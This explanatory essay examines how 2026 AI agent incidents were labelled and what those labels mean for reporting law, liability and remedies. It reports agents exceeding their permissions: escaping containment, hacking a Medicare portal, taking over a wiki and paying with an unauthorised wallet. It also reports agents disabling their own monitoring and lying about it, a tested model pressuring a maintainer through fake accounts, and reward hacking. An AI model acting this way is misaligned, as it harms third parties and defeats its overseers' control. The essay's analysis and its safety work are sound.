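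The law on frontier risks did not require a report of the Hugging Face incident, which is unsurprising given its wording. There were no reported injuries and no sign of a billion dollars in damage. The deception category comes closest, since the models got round OpenAI's controls, but the state would have needed to find that they had deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. The lack of a reporting requirement is still awkward, because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" about possible loss of control.

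State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local, which published Pho's article, that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

It also did not cover an episode in May, when OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed what it now calls the "wiki incident". Yet Fortune reported that the European Commission had confirmed receiving a report about it from OpenAI. That report does not prove that the episode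 met the EU's definition, because the Commission would not say when it arrived and a company may report something out of caution.

No company is publicly known to have reported an incident under SB 53. That is weak evidence that none has, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information about incidents each year from 2027.

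In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### "Misaligned", "rogue" and "concerning"

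On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, and news outlets labelled them differently. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) used "safety incidents", a term that could describe a fault in any machine. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* described how the events looked to the people who discovered them. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) presented the agents as rebels. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) used "rogue" in the headline and "misalignment" in the summary.

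By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) explains that "misalignment" means a model failed to follow instructions or took actions its developer had not authorised and would not have wanted. In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Both agents had questioned in their written reasoning whether their actions were acceptable. Most of the cases dated from May or June, and OpenAI often took months to discover or disclose them.

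The Australian government used the language of crime for another OpenAI case. According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), in June an agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign so far that it had reached personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

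Unlike "misaligned", the words "hack" and "breach" imply a victim. A victim needs to know quickly what someone took, so the complaint about delay is natural. The two words are less informative about why the agent did it.

On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. "Over-persistence" suggests that the agent tried too hard to finish its task and needs clearer limits. The term fits the weakened monitoring better than the false denial.

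### The UK institute's test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

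AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In its August report, AISI acknowledged that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) called the actions "unsanctioned" and examined how alignment failures had contributed. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

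AISI, which ran the test, admitted faults in it, and the developer criticised its own model. Neither blamed the other entirely, although "unsanctioned" and "dishonesty" both describe what the model did rather than what AISI had allowed.

The cause was different in four earlier incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that an outside partner had built the tests, and that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The models still gained access to real systems, but the people supervising the tests had also misinformed them.

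### Amazon blames a user

Amazon gave the opposite explanation for an outage involving Kiro, its AI coding tool. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, the tool decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. The outage lasted 13 hours and affected one region of a service that customers use to track their cloud spending.

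Amazon disputed the report's emphasis and called the event "user error, not AI error". It said an engineer had broader permissions than expected because of misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any programming tool or by hand. Amazon then introduced measures such as mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

The "user" was an Amazon employee working with Amazon's tool under Amazon's access rules, so the label left responsibility within the company, but it protected the reputation of a product Amazon sells. The engineer resembles the operator in Elish's moral crumple zone, although Amazon's remedy dealt with the access rules as well as the individual. OWASP would call the permissions problem "excessive agency".

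Amazon's explanation is plausible about permissions, since Kiro could not have deleted something it had no access to. But an engineer with the same access might not have deleted the environment, and the label "user error" leaves out Kiro's choice to delete it.

The table compares the labels. The last two columns are an interpretation of what a reader who knows nothing else about the case would infer from each label.

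| Case | Words used | Cause suggested | Remedy suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI: "misaligned"; press: "rogue" | What the models had learned, or a will of their own | Retrain the models, or contain them |
| Medicare portal | Government and press: "hacked", "breached" | An intrusion by OpenAI's agent | Secure the portal; tell victims sooner |
| Weakened monitoring | OpenAI: possibly "benign" over-persistence | Too much effort on a legitimate task | Teach agents when to stop |
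| UK test | AISI: "unsanctioned"; Anthropic: "dishonesty" | The model's conduct | Retrain the model; restrict the test |
| Kiro outage | Amazon: "user error" | An employee's permissions | Tighten access; review changes |

A machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), treats the Hugging Face incident as a malfunction or a failure of containment. Australia's signals intelligence agency responded to the incident by urging care in deploying agents, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026). That advice is for deployers, although the incident began in a developer's own test.

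### Does "misaligned" hide human decisions?

Critics of the word can find much of their evidence in OpenAI's own account. OpenAI had not applied its customer protections to the test. It later found that adding its usual ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in these exercises more than a hundredfold. Its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning were not running either. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. One internal team had noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand their significance.

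People made all of these decisions, but a headline about "misaligned" or "rogue" agents omits them. OpenAI's own account does disclose the missing safeguards, as a separate factor alongside misalignment. Readers are more likely to miss the human decisions when they see only a short summary or when a company publishes only the label.

The argument for the label "misaligned" is that permissions and supervision don't fully explain the agents' behaviour. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some agents that found the others' messages refused to take part because they judged the activity unethical, while others with similar opportunities continued. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), which reports AISI's later experiments, found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm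 real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. Stronger access controls would have prevented the damage but would not have corrected this tendency, which the model might carry into a deployer's systems.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat an agent's misbehavior as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. Labeling the misbehavior "user error" would give researchers no reason to investigate it.

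But a fault that no operator introduced may still come from the developer. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, and that the training had reinforced it. In an essay that Forlini quotes, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio similarly argued that the program that scores a model rewards cheating when it fails to detect it. "Misaligned" is a fair description if readers understand that developers do the aligning. "Rogue" is worse because it suggests that the agent abandoned its training, although it may have been doing what training had rewarded.

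Researchers have also used the word to organise their work. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Because companies choose what to disclose, the public incidents might not include a similar event that a company called user error.

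Recording an agent's permissions separately from the incident's label would make the choice of label less important. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends collecting activity logs, documentation of the system and its access, and details of the tools the agent used. The only items SB 53 requires on its reporting form are the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use. A developer could complete the form without stating what the agent had access to or who granted that access.

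### Who is legally liable

Lawyers have few precedents for deciding who is responsible when an AI acts on its own, which AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) calls an "untested legal question". Computer crime laws usually require a person to have intended the unauthorised access, and that intent would be hard to prove against a company that had tried to isolate its models. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore discusses how criminal and privacy law might apply and advises organisations on how to respond to such incidents.

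Civil claims are easier to imagine, because negligence does not require intent. A company whose systems an agent had damaged could ask why the developer ran the test without its usual monitoring. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault. Calling an agent "rogue" is therefore not a defence there, just as Air Canada could not avoid liability by treating its chatbot as a separate entity.

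### What developers changed

OpenAI now rewards models for recognising an impossible task and stopping safely, and trains them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It also blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

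Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and found none as severe as the four it already knew about. AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests and improved its isolation and monitoring.

Most of these measures restrict what a model can access or make it easier for people to intervene. Both companies tightened access after their incidents, although OpenAI called its problem misalignment and Amazon called its problem user error. Only OpenAI's label also led to changes in how the company trains its models.
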